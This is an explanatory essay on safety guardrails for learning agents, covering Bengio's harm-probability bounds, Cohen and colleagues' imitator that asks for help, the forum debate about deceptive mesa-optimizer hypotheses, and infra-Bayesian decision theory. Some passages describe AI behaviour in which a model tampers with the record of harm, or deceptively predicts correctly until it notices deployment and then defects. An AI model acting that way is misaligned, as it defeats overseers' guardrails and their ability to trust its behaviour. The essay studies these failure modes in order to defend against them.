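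Let W be 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. W is a supermartingale, which means that it does not rise on average. For example, suppose a coin is fair and a learner gives weight 0.5 each to "fair" and "80% heads", so W starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the weight of "fair" falls to 0.25/0.65 and W rises to 2.6. If it lands tails, the weight rises to 0.25/0.35 and W falls to 1.4. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

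A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. If the quantity were a stock price and the chance were higher, buying at the start and selling after a tenfold rise would make a profit on average, which is impossible if the price does not rise on average. The same argument works for any factor, and it applies to the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight.

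The true theory can do about as badly as this allows. Suppose a rival theory predicts with certainty that the first observation will be a 1, the true theory gives that a probability of only 0.1, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. The 1 appears one time in ten. When it does, if the true theory started with a small weight, that weight falls to about a tenth of what it was, and no later data can restore it.

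The guardrail for dependent data keeps a set of plausible theories and uses the highest harm probability that any of them gives. To choose the set, it ranks the theories by posterior weight, so that w₁ is the largest, and keeps the theory in place n if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

A theory stays in the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at every step. When it does, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true probability for every action the guardrail checks.

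### A worked example

Suppose three theories, A, B and C, each started with a prior weight of 0.1, and the data have ruled out everything else.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Share of running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 = 1 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.082 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 / 1.00 = 0.02 | 0.9 |

The Bayesian model average is 0.0009 + 0.004 + 0.018, or about 0.023. A guardrail that used this average with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action.

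At 90% confidence, δ is 0.1 and α must be below 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. C's share is 0.02, so C stays in the set and the bound is 0.9. At 50% confidence, α must only be below 0.05. With α at 0.045, the guardrail drops C but keeps B, and the bound falls to 0.05. The guardrail would therefore reject the action at 90% confidence and allow it at 50%.

The guardrail can't drop C at 90% confidence, even though the learner gives C a weight of only 0.02. That weight is only as reliable as the whole prior, whereas the theorem assumes nothing about the prior except that it gave the true theory at least 0.1. If C is true, the theorem allows up to a 20% chance that its weight falls to 0.02 or lower at some point in the run, so the guardrail can drop C only at confidence levels below 80%.

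Ranking the theories first makes a large difference. The paper also gives a weaker bound, which divides the largest product of weight and harm probability by δ times the true theory's prior. The largest product here is 0.018, so the weaker bound is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 50%. The first is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The rule for independent data would pick C and give 0.9.

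In the invented CoinRun level from earlier, "reach the coin" had weight 0.3 and "go right" had weight 0.7. A 90% guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true requires α below 0.03, so both hypotheses stay in the set. If going to the wrong target counts as harm, the guardrail rejects both directions, and the agent has to ask or do nothing.

### What the guardrail needs in practice

To choose α, developers need a lower limit on the prior weight of a theory they haven't identified. Under Bengio's prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down starts with a weight of 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). For 90% confidence, α would have to be below 8 × 10^(−32), and any theory with a share larger than α could block an action. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. It also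 includes a simulation that measures how much useful activity the guardrail blocks.

Bengio and his co-authors also consider an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. The true theory describes when harm occurs, and a rival describes when the system records it. While the recording works, both predict the same data, so their relative weight stays the same as in the prior. If the recording fails, the data come from the faulty record and favour the rival. The data therefore never favour the true theory over the rival, but with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the set while the recording works. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This partly answers Greenblatt's worry about rules that imitate human judgement, but it assumes that the candidate theories include one that describes actual harm and that this theory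 has enough weight.

These results apply to exact posteriors, which Bengio's plan can only approximate. Finding the set of plausible theories is also much harder than estimating the posterior. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists as a further open problem how to correct for the approximation's errors when the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

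### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

An agent whose guardrail rejects everything achieves nothing, so an obvious alternative is to let it ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a learner that tries to act as a human demonstrator would. Developers usually train an imitator before deploying it, but this one never stops learning. Its environment never resets, so a mistake can have lasting effects. Both the environment and the demonstrator may behave randomly, so the learner can't discard a hypothesis just because the demonstrator once did something to which that hypothesis assigned a low probability.

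The learner keeps the leading hypotheses about the demonstrator, chosen with the same kind of α rule as the guardrail's. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it, and asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability. Suppose one hypothesis gives probabilities of 0.9 to left and 0.1 to right, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The learner goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If one leading hypothesis gives a disastrous action probability 1 and another gives it probability 0, the lowest probabilities are all 0 and the learner always asks.

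As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the learner is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator is. Asking the demonstrator raises the action's total probability a little, because the demonstrator might then choose it. If the chance of asking is 0.3, the total probability of any action is at most 1.3 times the demonstrator's, and the excess shrinks as the learner asks less often.

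Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner's questions to the demonstrator rapidly become rarer. They also prove an upper bound on the probability of an event when the learner acts, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time. The learner is therefore about as safe as the person it imitates, provided that person is available to answer its questions. It can't be expected to do the task much better than that person.

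### Deceptive hypotheses with more weight than the truth

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, michaelcohen (2021) presented the theorem as a limit on what a mesa-optimizer could accomplish. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that pursues its own goals. In a Bayesian learner, it could be a hypothesis that simulates an agent. The agent predicts the demonstrator correctly for a long time, then makes a false prediction when acting on it would serve the agent's goals. The question was whether such a deceptive hypothesis could defeat the learner if it had more prior weight than the true hypothesis.

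The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a scenario in which many deceptive hypotheses make the same predictions as the true hypothesis until they have displaced it from the leading set, then all diverge from it at once. Cohen replied that this cannot happen if α is low enough. The true hypothesis loses no weight relative to the others while their predictions match, and its weight rarely falls far in any case.

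Koen Holtman gave an example that shows how much depends on α. There are 10 billion hypotheses with equal priors, one of them is true, and all fit the data so far. With α at 10^(−4), only 10,000 can be in the leading set. If the learner breaks ties arbitrarily, the chance that the truth is among them is one in a million. If the truth is left out and the leading hypotheses all predict the same fatal action, the learner takes it without asking. With α at 10^(−11), all 10 billion stay in the set, including the truth, so the learner asks.

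Cohen had said that the learner would eventually remove hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. Holtman pointed out that this helps little if an error in one of those hypotheses kills the demonstrator. The learner would then get no reply to its questions and would learn that the right behaviour is to do nothing. Holtman accepted that the method works with a low enough α.

So having more weight than the truth isn't enough for a deceptive hypothesis to control the learner's actions, but such a hypothesis can force the learner to ask many questions. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, imagined N hypotheses, of which one is true, and N dangerous decisions. On one decision, unknown in advance, all the false hypotheses imply that the same catastrophic action is right. On every other decision, a single false hypothesis implies that the correct action is wrong. The learner would have to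 ask every time, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1 divided by the truth's prior weight. Christiano thought that this weight could be below 2^(−10^14) for a model of a human, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

Cohen conceded the arithmetic but thought the case unrealistic. He argued that ordinary data would quickly eliminate most false hypotheses, and that the weight of the deceptive ones relative to the truth would then be what matters. Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for a demonstrator who never acts randomly and has two possible actions. It assumes that the true hypothesis has prior weight at least p and that the deceptive hypotheses together have at most m. The learner adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses behind each action. It takes the action with more weight if that action leads by more than m or if no surviving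 hypothesis supports the other, and otherwise it asks the demonstrator.

While the surviving weight is much larger than m, each answer removes about half of it, so the first stage takes roughly log(1/m) questions. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis of weight p or more from a remainder of about m, so the second stage takes at most about m/p questions. With m = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the total is around 17. But if the deceptive hypotheses have 2^100 times the weight of the truth, the second stage could take about 10^30 questions.

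Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for such a demonstrator, but he gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. For models a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the intended one took 100 more bits to describe than an effective deceptive one. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a deceptive one has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it.

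They also disagreed about when deceptive hypotheses would turn against the learner. Cohen thought they would tend to do so at the same few important moments, so one question could expose many of them. Christiano replied that a competent deceiver would avoid any moment when others were likely to turn, because the learner would ask then.

Christiano's worry about the ratio seems to me the most important objection to using the theorem in practice. Cohen is right that low prior weight alone doesn't exclude the truth, but the resources required depend on the ratio, and nobody in the discussion could estimate it.

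### Whether realizability is the real weakness

Hubinger first objected that the theorem assumes the trained model is a perfect Bayesian, and so assumes the problem away. Rohin Shah pointed out that the theorem treats the training process as Bayesian, and that this process selects among models that may be deceptive. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the work, but he still doubted that real training works this way. Gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps, finds one model that is easy to reach. He didn't see how it could supply all the leading hypotheses, and he expected networks trained the same way to make highly correlated errors. When Vlad Mikulik raised a similar concern about correlated errors, Cohen replied that he claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

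Kosoy proposed training a predictor on a large number of artificial environments drawn from a prior, rewarding it for accurate predictions and letting it ask when unsure. Hubinger thought a deceptive model would behave well until it noticed that it had left training, for example from the date in internet text. Kosoy answered that if the real environment is effectively another draw from the same prior, nothing distinguishes it from training. She argued that Hubinger's objection was therefore really to the realizability assumption, not to the difference between deep learning and Bayesian methods. He agreed that the difficulty was realizability as she defined it, and seriously questioned whether the assumption would hold in practice.

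Kosoy's answer works for her own proposal but not for Cohen's learner. Even if the true hypothesis is on the list, that learner needs several leading hypotheses at once, and gradient descent may not provide them. However, realizability is perhaps more plausible for an imitator than for other agents because, as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* notes, the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) later defended advanced imitators against six arguments that they could cause human extinction, including the argument from deceptive models.

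### When every hypothesis is false

If the true theory has a prior weight of 0, δ times that weight is also 0, so no positive α satisfies the condition in the harm theorem. The learner's predictions then depend on how the truth differs from the hypotheses.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a learner that watches coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at first. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to

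(h + 1) / (n + 2),

which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin really has a fixed bias, this converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the learner misses the pattern but settles on 1/2, the best approximation that its hypotheses allow.

Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After the run of 64 heads, the learner has seen 85 heads in 127 flips and gives heads a probability of 86/129, or about 0.67. The next 128 flips are all tails, but the learner keeps favouring heads for about the first third of them. By the end of the run it gives tails a probability of about 0.67, and the next 256 flips are all heads. This continues forever, with each stretch of wrong predictions about twice as long as the one before. A much cruder rule, which always predicts a repeat of the last flip, would be wrong only once per run.

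As in the earlier example with the monsters, the learner still grows more confident. The standard deviation of its posterior for the coin's bias falls from about 0.04 after 127 flips to about 0.03 after 255.

Keeping a set of plausible hypotheses would not help much either. After the 128 tails, every bias that fits the data at least a thousandth as well as the best one gives heads a probability below 0.45, but the next 256 flips are certain to be heads. If heads means harm, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would allow the first flips in that run.

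One could repair this learner by adding the doubling pattern to its list, but a learner in the real world is less complex than its environment, as described earlier. A commenter on the post questioned whether learning requires an exact simulation of the environment. Suppose a learner has to find out whether a function measures the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, or the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell which one the function measures by asking for its value on a single network in which every point is connected to every other. The reply was that such cases are contrived. It is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. Infra-Bayesian theory therefore uses credal sets,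 which can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

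## How infra-Bayesian decision theory represents beliefs, updates and chooses

A learner has to run its hypotheses to get predictions from them, so each hypothesis must take less computation to run than the learner itself. This means no hypothesis can exactly describe a world that contains the learner. A larger learner has the same problem, because the world that contains it is more complex too.

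In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy points out that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself either, because if it could look up what it was about to do, it could do the opposite. Agents that modify themselves or deal with one another face the same difficulty. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that if an agent called Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob himself.

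Kosoy calls Bayesian agents dogmatic because all their hypotheses are computationally simple, so they give probability 1 to the false claim that the world is simple. An agent that uses credal sets need not assume this. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0. The matching credal set contains every distribution that gives this pattern probability 1, including those in which the odd-numbered bits follow a rule that no computer could run.

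Averaging over all the distributions in this set, as a Bayesian could, gives a single distribution with definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. If they are fair coin flips under that distribution, for example, the probability that the next ten are all 1 is 1 in 1,024. The learner knows nothing that supports this number and could lose heavily by betting on it.

### Sets of probabilities before infra-Bayesianism

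Philosophers and economists have worked with sets of probabilities for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions but disagree with one another. Isaac Levi, who used the term "credal set", argued that one person can be as divided as a group. Peter Walley developed the statistical theory in a 1991 book. Levi and Walley both distinguished an unsettled belief from an exact belief that is hard to measure.

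Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows that a set of distributions can represent beliefs that a single distribution can't. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution makes both choices maximise expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. If the belief is instead a set of distributions in which the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Someone who ranks bets by their lowest probability of winning therefore makes both choices. Some later experiments suggest that this pattern is less common than people usually assume.

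In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences fit this rule. An agent whose preferences satisfy their axioms behaves as if it had a closed convex set of distributions and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. One axiom, uncertainty aversion, means that if the agent likes two options equally, it finds a mixture of them at least as good as either one. Another, certainty-independence, means that its preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same guaranteed outcome. They also showed that the agent's preferences determine the set uniquely, unless it is indifferent between all options.

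Maximin is one of several possible rules for a credal set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* discusses it alongside an older rule by Truman Bewley, which ranks one option above another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. Bewley's rule leaves many pairs of options unranked, so it doesn't always give an answer to an agent that has to act.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the idea of using sets of distributions largely on their own. adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, reports that they heard about Walley's work only after finishing most of their research. Kosoy and Appel applied the idea to reinforcement learning, added a new way of updating, and extended it to environments that contain predictors of the agent.

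### Lower expectations and a prior over sets

The lower expectation of a reward f over a credal set C is the smallest expected value that any distribution μ in the set gives it:

E_C[f] = min over μ in C of E_μ[f].

The maximin rule chooses the policy whose lower expectation is highest. Kosoy and Appel (who posts as Diffractor) published the founding texts in 2020. One of them, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, describes the minimum as the choice of an imaginary adversary called Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst distribution in the set. The real environment needn't be hostile. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the lower expectation, and it may be much higher.

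In the invented CoinRun level, the coin lay to the left and the agent had time to reach only one end. Suppose the agent's credal set gives "reach the coin" any probability from 0.1 to 0.6. Going left then guarantees 0.1 and going right guarantees 0.4. Asking a person guarantees 1 − *c*, so the agent asks whenever *c* is below 0.6. The Bayesian agent, with a weight of 0.3 on "reach the coin", asked only when *c* was below 0.3.

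An agent that chose a direction by tossing a fair coin would guarantee itself 0.5, so it would ask only when *c* is below 0.5. But Diffractor and Vanessa don't assume an agent has a trustworthy source of randomness. A random number generator is part of the environment, where it might be biased or an adversary might read it. In their theory, policies are deterministic, and consulting a generator is one more action with uncertain results.

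An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't put everything it is unsure about into one set. It has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but each hypothesis is a credal set. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and credal set Cᵢ, the value of a policy is

w₁ × E_C₁[f] + w₂ × E_C₂[f] + …

Each hypothesis is a set of distributions. The agent takes the minimum within each set and a weighted average across the sets. If each set contains a single distribution, this is the Bayesian model average. Aryal and colleagues contrast this with a Knightian mixture, which merges the sets without weights and takes one minimum over the result. The designer has to decide which uncertainties get weights, and much of the agent's behaviour depends on that decision.

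### A bet against a better predictor

A Dutch book is a series of bets that look fair to someone beforehand but are sure to lose that person money. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses one to argue that a Bayesian does badly against an agent it can't model. This agent, Omega, has two yes-no questions. Each answer is "yes" with probability 0.5, independently of the other. In every round Omega asks one of the questions, and its opponent bets on "yes", bets on "no" or declines. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega is good at predicting the true answers and how its opponent will bet.

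Bob, a Bayesian, has a joint distribution over the answers and over which question Omega will ask. He assumes that what he says has no influence on either. Whichever question comes, one of the two answers then has a probability of at least 0.5 by his own lights, so he expects to win at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and always bets. But the chance that his planned answers to both questions are right is only 0.25. Otherwise, Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His true expected payoff per round is

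0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

Bob keeps losing even if he revises his probabilities. If he notices that the answer tends to be "no" when Omega asks a certain question, he will switch to "no", and Omega will change its choice of questions. As long as he has a single joint distribution and assumes that his answers have no influence, he will expect to profit from the next bet. He could stop losing by assuming that Omega's choice depends on his answer, but he would have to accept what the post calls an odd causal structure.

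Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains every way in which Omega's choice of question might depend on the true answers. Suppose she plans to say "yes" to both questions. In one distribution in her set, Omega asks a question whose answer is "no" whenever there is one, which gives her −0.475. Some distribution does the same for any other pair of answers. Betting on only one question is no better, because Omega might ask it only when she would be wrong, which would lose her 0.5 on average. Declining guarantees 0, so she declines.

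If Omega really picks questions at random, Ingrid gives up 0.05 per round by refusing to bet. She could allow for this by giving weight w to the hypothesis that Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers, and the rest to her credal set. Betting is then worth 0.05w − 0.475(1 − w), which is positive only when w is above about 0.905. So she can still bet, but only if she has good evidence that Omega isn't exploiting her.

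### Why separate updating breaks a good plan

Critics of imprecise probability have long argued that it handles sequences of decisions badly. In a version of an example by Adam Elga, an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and another bet does the reverse. Each has a lower expectation of −10, so an agent that considers each alone refuses both, even though taking both wins 5 for certain. An agent that applies maximin to whole plans accepts both, provided it knows that both offers are coming.

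An infra-Bayesian agent therefore evaluates whole policies. It could choose one at the start and follow it, but then it would have to plan for every possible history in advance. Kosoy and Appel wanted an update rule with dynamic consistency, which means the agent can decide as it goes and still do what the best initial policy required.

The standard update rule for credal sets, which conditions every distribution on what the agent has observed, lacks this property. Suppose a light comes on with probability 0.5, and call this event L. The agent is uncertain between two distributions, P and Q, and assigns them no weights. If the light stays off, the agent receives 0 under P and 1 under Q. If it comes on, the agent chooses between action A, which yields 0.5 under both, and action B, which yields 0.9 under P and 0.1 under Q.

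| Plan for when the light comes on | Value under P | Value under Q | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 | 0.45 |

The best plan is B. But suppose the light comes on and the agent conditions P and Q on it. Action A is now worth 0.5 under both, while action B is worth 0.9 under P and 0.1 under Q. The lowest value of B is therefore 0.1, so the agent switches to A, even though its plan already allowed for the light coming on. B was the best plan despite its poor result under Q because the reward under Q would be 1 if the light stayed off, and conditioning discards that information.

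### Scaled measures and added constants

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to store two more numbers with each distribution. The belief becomes a set of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution, λ scales it and b is a constant. A pair gives a reward f the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent uses the lowest value that any pair in the set gives. A plain credal set is the case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

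When the agent observes L, it updates each pair in two steps. It first restricts the measure to L without rescaling, so the remaining total weight reflects how probable L was. It then adds to b the expected reward from the cases L rules out. P gave the light a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0 without the light, so it now has scale 0.5 and constant 0. Q gave a reward of 1 without the light, so it has scale 0.5 and constant 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Action A is worth 0.25 under P and 0.75 under Q, while B is worth 0.45 under P and 0.55 under Q. These values match the table, so the agent stays with B.

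Renormalisation returns the values to the range from 0 to 1. E(0) is the lowest value the set gives to a reward that is always 0, and E(1) is the lowest value it gives to a reward that is always 1. In the example, E(0) is the smaller of 0 and 0.5, which is 0, and E(1) is the smaller of 0.5 and 1, which is 0.5. The agent subtracts E(0) from every constant, then divides every scale and constant by E(1) − E(0). P ends up with scale 1 and constant 0, and Q with scale 1 and constant 1. Action A is now worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.9. The ranking can't change, because every value goes through the same subtraction and division.

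An infra-Bayesian agent with several hypotheses also uses the divisor to update their weights. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's E(1) − E(0), whereas a Bayesian would multiply it by the probability the hypothesis gave to the observation. For a single distribution, the divisor is the probability of L, so the rule reduces to ordinary updating. For a credal set, the divisor depends on the rewards outside L. If these are 0 under every distribution in the set, the divisor is the lowest probability that any of them gives to L. If they are all 1, it is the highest.

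So an infra-Bayesian agent's conclusions from evidence depend partly on its goals, unlike a Bayesian's. They also depend on its plans, as an example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it earns 1 for naming the side showing. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments, and the coin has landed heads.

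The right answer after heads depends on what the agent would have said after tails. If it would have said "tails", the constants are 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" after heads then guarantees 0.5, while saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25. If it would have mistakenly said "heads" after tails, the constant for COPY falls to 0, so saying "tails" after heads guarantees 0 and saying "heads" guarantees 0.25.

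The drawback is that the agent has to know the value of situations it is no longer in, and adamShimi notes that the theory doesn't solve the problem of computing that value. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* works through an application of the update rule and finds that an agent's updates become extremely sensitive to outliers if it cares a great deal about outcomes that its past observations make unlikely.

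The constants remove the practical harm from dilation, a well-known objection to credal sets. In an example by Roger White, someone takes a proposition you know nothing about and writes whichever is true, the proposition or its negation, on the heads side of a fair coin. They write the other on the tails side and paint over the coin so you can't tell which side is heads. The coin lands with the proposition facing up. Heads had probability 0.5 before the toss, but its probability now equals the proposition's, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had come up.

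Suppose you can have 0.4 for certain or a bet that pays 1 on heads. Beforehand, the bet is better because its expected value is 0.5. After conditioning, its lowest expected value is 0, so you would take the 0.4 whichever side came up. With the constants, you would keep the bet. If x is the probability of the proposition, the bet contributes 0.5x in the case you see and 0.5(1 − x) in the case you don't, for a total of 0.5 whatever x is. Switching to the certain payment in the case you see would give 0.2 + 0.5(1 − x), which could be as low as 0.2.

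An infradistribution is a set of such pairs that satisfies a few conditions. The set is closed and convex, because adding limits or mixtures of its members never changes a minimum. It includes every pair that would not lower the minimum for any reward, so two sets that give every reward the same minimum count as one belief. It is also normalised so that E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1.

The theory has an equivalent form without sets, which Kosoy finds more elegant. In it, an infradistribution is a function that assigns a value to every possible reward. Raising the reward never lowers the value, and the value of an average of two rewards is at least the average of their values. This second property, concavity, means that hedging can help. Either of Elga's bets alone guarantees only −10, but half of each guarantees 2.5. For an ordinary probability distribution, the value of the average equals the average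 of the values, so hedging never raises the expected value.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, Omega shows an agent two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box or both. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, recommends taking both because the contents are already fixed. But agents that take both leave with $1,000, while those that take only the opaque box leave with $1,000,000.

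Standard reinforcement learning can't state this problem directly, because its environments respond to what the agent does and not to its policy. Kosoy and Appel replace the one environment that depends on the policy with a set of ordinary environments, one for each prediction Omega might have made. Maximin alone then gives the wrong answer:

| Choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Lowest value |
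|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

They therefore add a rule that the agent receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, if it ever contradicts the prediction. The $0 and the $1,001,000 in the table become infinite. Murphy always avoids giving the agent an infinite reward, so the worst case is one in which Omega predicted correctly. The lowest value is now $1,000,000 for the opaque box and $1,000 for both boxes, so the agent takes only the opaque box. The agent's observations can never refute the rule, because Omega's predictions are never wrong.

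This looks like a trick, and Kosoy says she first introduced it as an ad hoc idea. She and Appel later found a more natural version, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions. An empty set represents something impossible, and the minimum over it is infinite by convention. An agent can also represent the dependence directly, with a function that assigns an infradistribution to each policy. Aryal and colleagues implemented a Newcomb agent this way.

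Counterfactual mugging shows how the constants and the infinite reward work together. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $499,950, but an agent that sees heads and thinks only about the future will refuse. An infra-Bayesian agent that sees heads has a constant of $500,000 for the environment in which Omega predicted payment, and 0 for the one in which it predicted refusal. An action that contradicts Omega's prediction gets the infinite reward, so each action has its lowest value in the environment where Omega predicted it. That value is $499,950 for paying and 0 for refusing. The agent chooses the action whose lowest value is higher, so it pays.

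This matches updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have been best to choose at the outset. Kosoy claims that infra-Bayesianism is the first fully formal version of that theory. She also says that an agent playing such a game repeatedly will converge to the updateless payoff if its prior includes the relevant hypothesis.

The variant in which both boxes are transparent remains difficult. Omega fills the larger box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. Murphy can choose an environment in which Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both. The larger box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and can't contradict the prediction. Murphy can therefore choose this environment without giving the agent infinite reward, so the agent can't guarantee itself the million.

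Kosoy and Appel avoid this by requiring pseudocausality, which means that the outcome must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero. Adding noise satisfies this condition. If the box is sometimes full regardless of Omega's prediction, even very rarely, a false prediction could be exposed, and a small chance of an infinite reward is still worth an infinite amount. Kosoy calls adding noise a little hacky and suggests that pseudocausality might instead be a reasonable limit on which problems are fair, but she isn't sure.

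### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

A commenter on the founding post raised the concern that an agent that plans for the worst might be unable to do anything useful, because almost any action could end in disaster. The commenter's example was a gambler choosing between slot machines while a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. Appel replied that the meteor doesn't affect the choice if the agent gives it ordinary weight. Suppose the agent gives 95% to the machines working normally and 5% to "anything could happen". In the worst case of the second hypothesis, the agent dies whatever it does, which lowers the value of every action equally.

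The commenter answered that some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, would still be worth something with a meteor on the way. In an invented example, gambling is worth 0.7 normally and 0 if the meteor comes, while goodbyes are worth 0.2 and 0.1. If the agent gives the normal case a weight of 95% and the meteor 5%, gambling is worth 0.665 and goodbyes 0.195, so it gambles. With no weights, gambling guarantees 0 and goodbyes guarantee 0.1, so it says goodbye. Appel agreed with the commenter about an agent with no weights.

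Kosoy's general reply is that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. For example, its prior can include the hypothesis that the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds is below some limit. If experience supports that hypothesis, the agent learns it and plans accordingly. All the agent needs to assume about the universe is that it has some simple properties an agent can exploit.

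This answers the claim that maximin agents must be paralysed, but it makes the prior very important. The agent acts sensibly about strokes only if its prior puts enough weight on a hypothesis that limits their probability. Greenblatt's objection about the prior therefore also applies here, and his example of code that might contain a zero-day remains difficult for the same reason.

The sets also need exact boundaries. In the CoinRun level, an agent whose set ran from 0.1 to 0.5 would guarantee 0.5 by going right, but if the upper limit were 0.6, it would guarantee only 0.4. Evidence too weak to justify a single probability may also be too weak to justify those limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a practical matter and recommends a model only as complex as the problem requires. That is reasonable for a philosopher describing beliefs, but a developer who wants a guarantee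 still has to be confident that the set contains the truth.

### Sets that never narrow, and mistakes nobody can undo

A credal set can be so wide that no evidence affects it. If an agent gives a hypothesis every probability from 0 to 1 and conditions each distribution separately, the range after any ordinary observation is still 0 to 1, because conditioning leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. Walley accepted this for complete ignorance, but thought that an agent with a slightly narrower set could learn. For example, if the range is 0.01 to 0.99 and the agent sees evidence 1,000 times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, the lower limit rises to about 0.91.

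Aryal and colleagues give an example in which the range of probabilities never narrows. The first arm of a slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities afresh at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, because it guarantees an expected payout of at least 0.4, even if the first has paid more for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive to lower its payout later. If there is no adversary, the agent loses reward at every step and never finds out.

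Adding a narrower hypothesis to the prior can help. Suppose the agent gives weight w to the hypothesis that the first arm pays with probability at least 0.6 on every pull, and the remaining weight to the original ranges. Pulling the first arm is then worth at least 0.6w + 0.3(1 − w), which exceeds 0.4 when w is above 1/3. Evidence can raise w, so the agent can learn to prefer the first arm, but only because its designer thought of a hypothesis in which that arm is reliably good.

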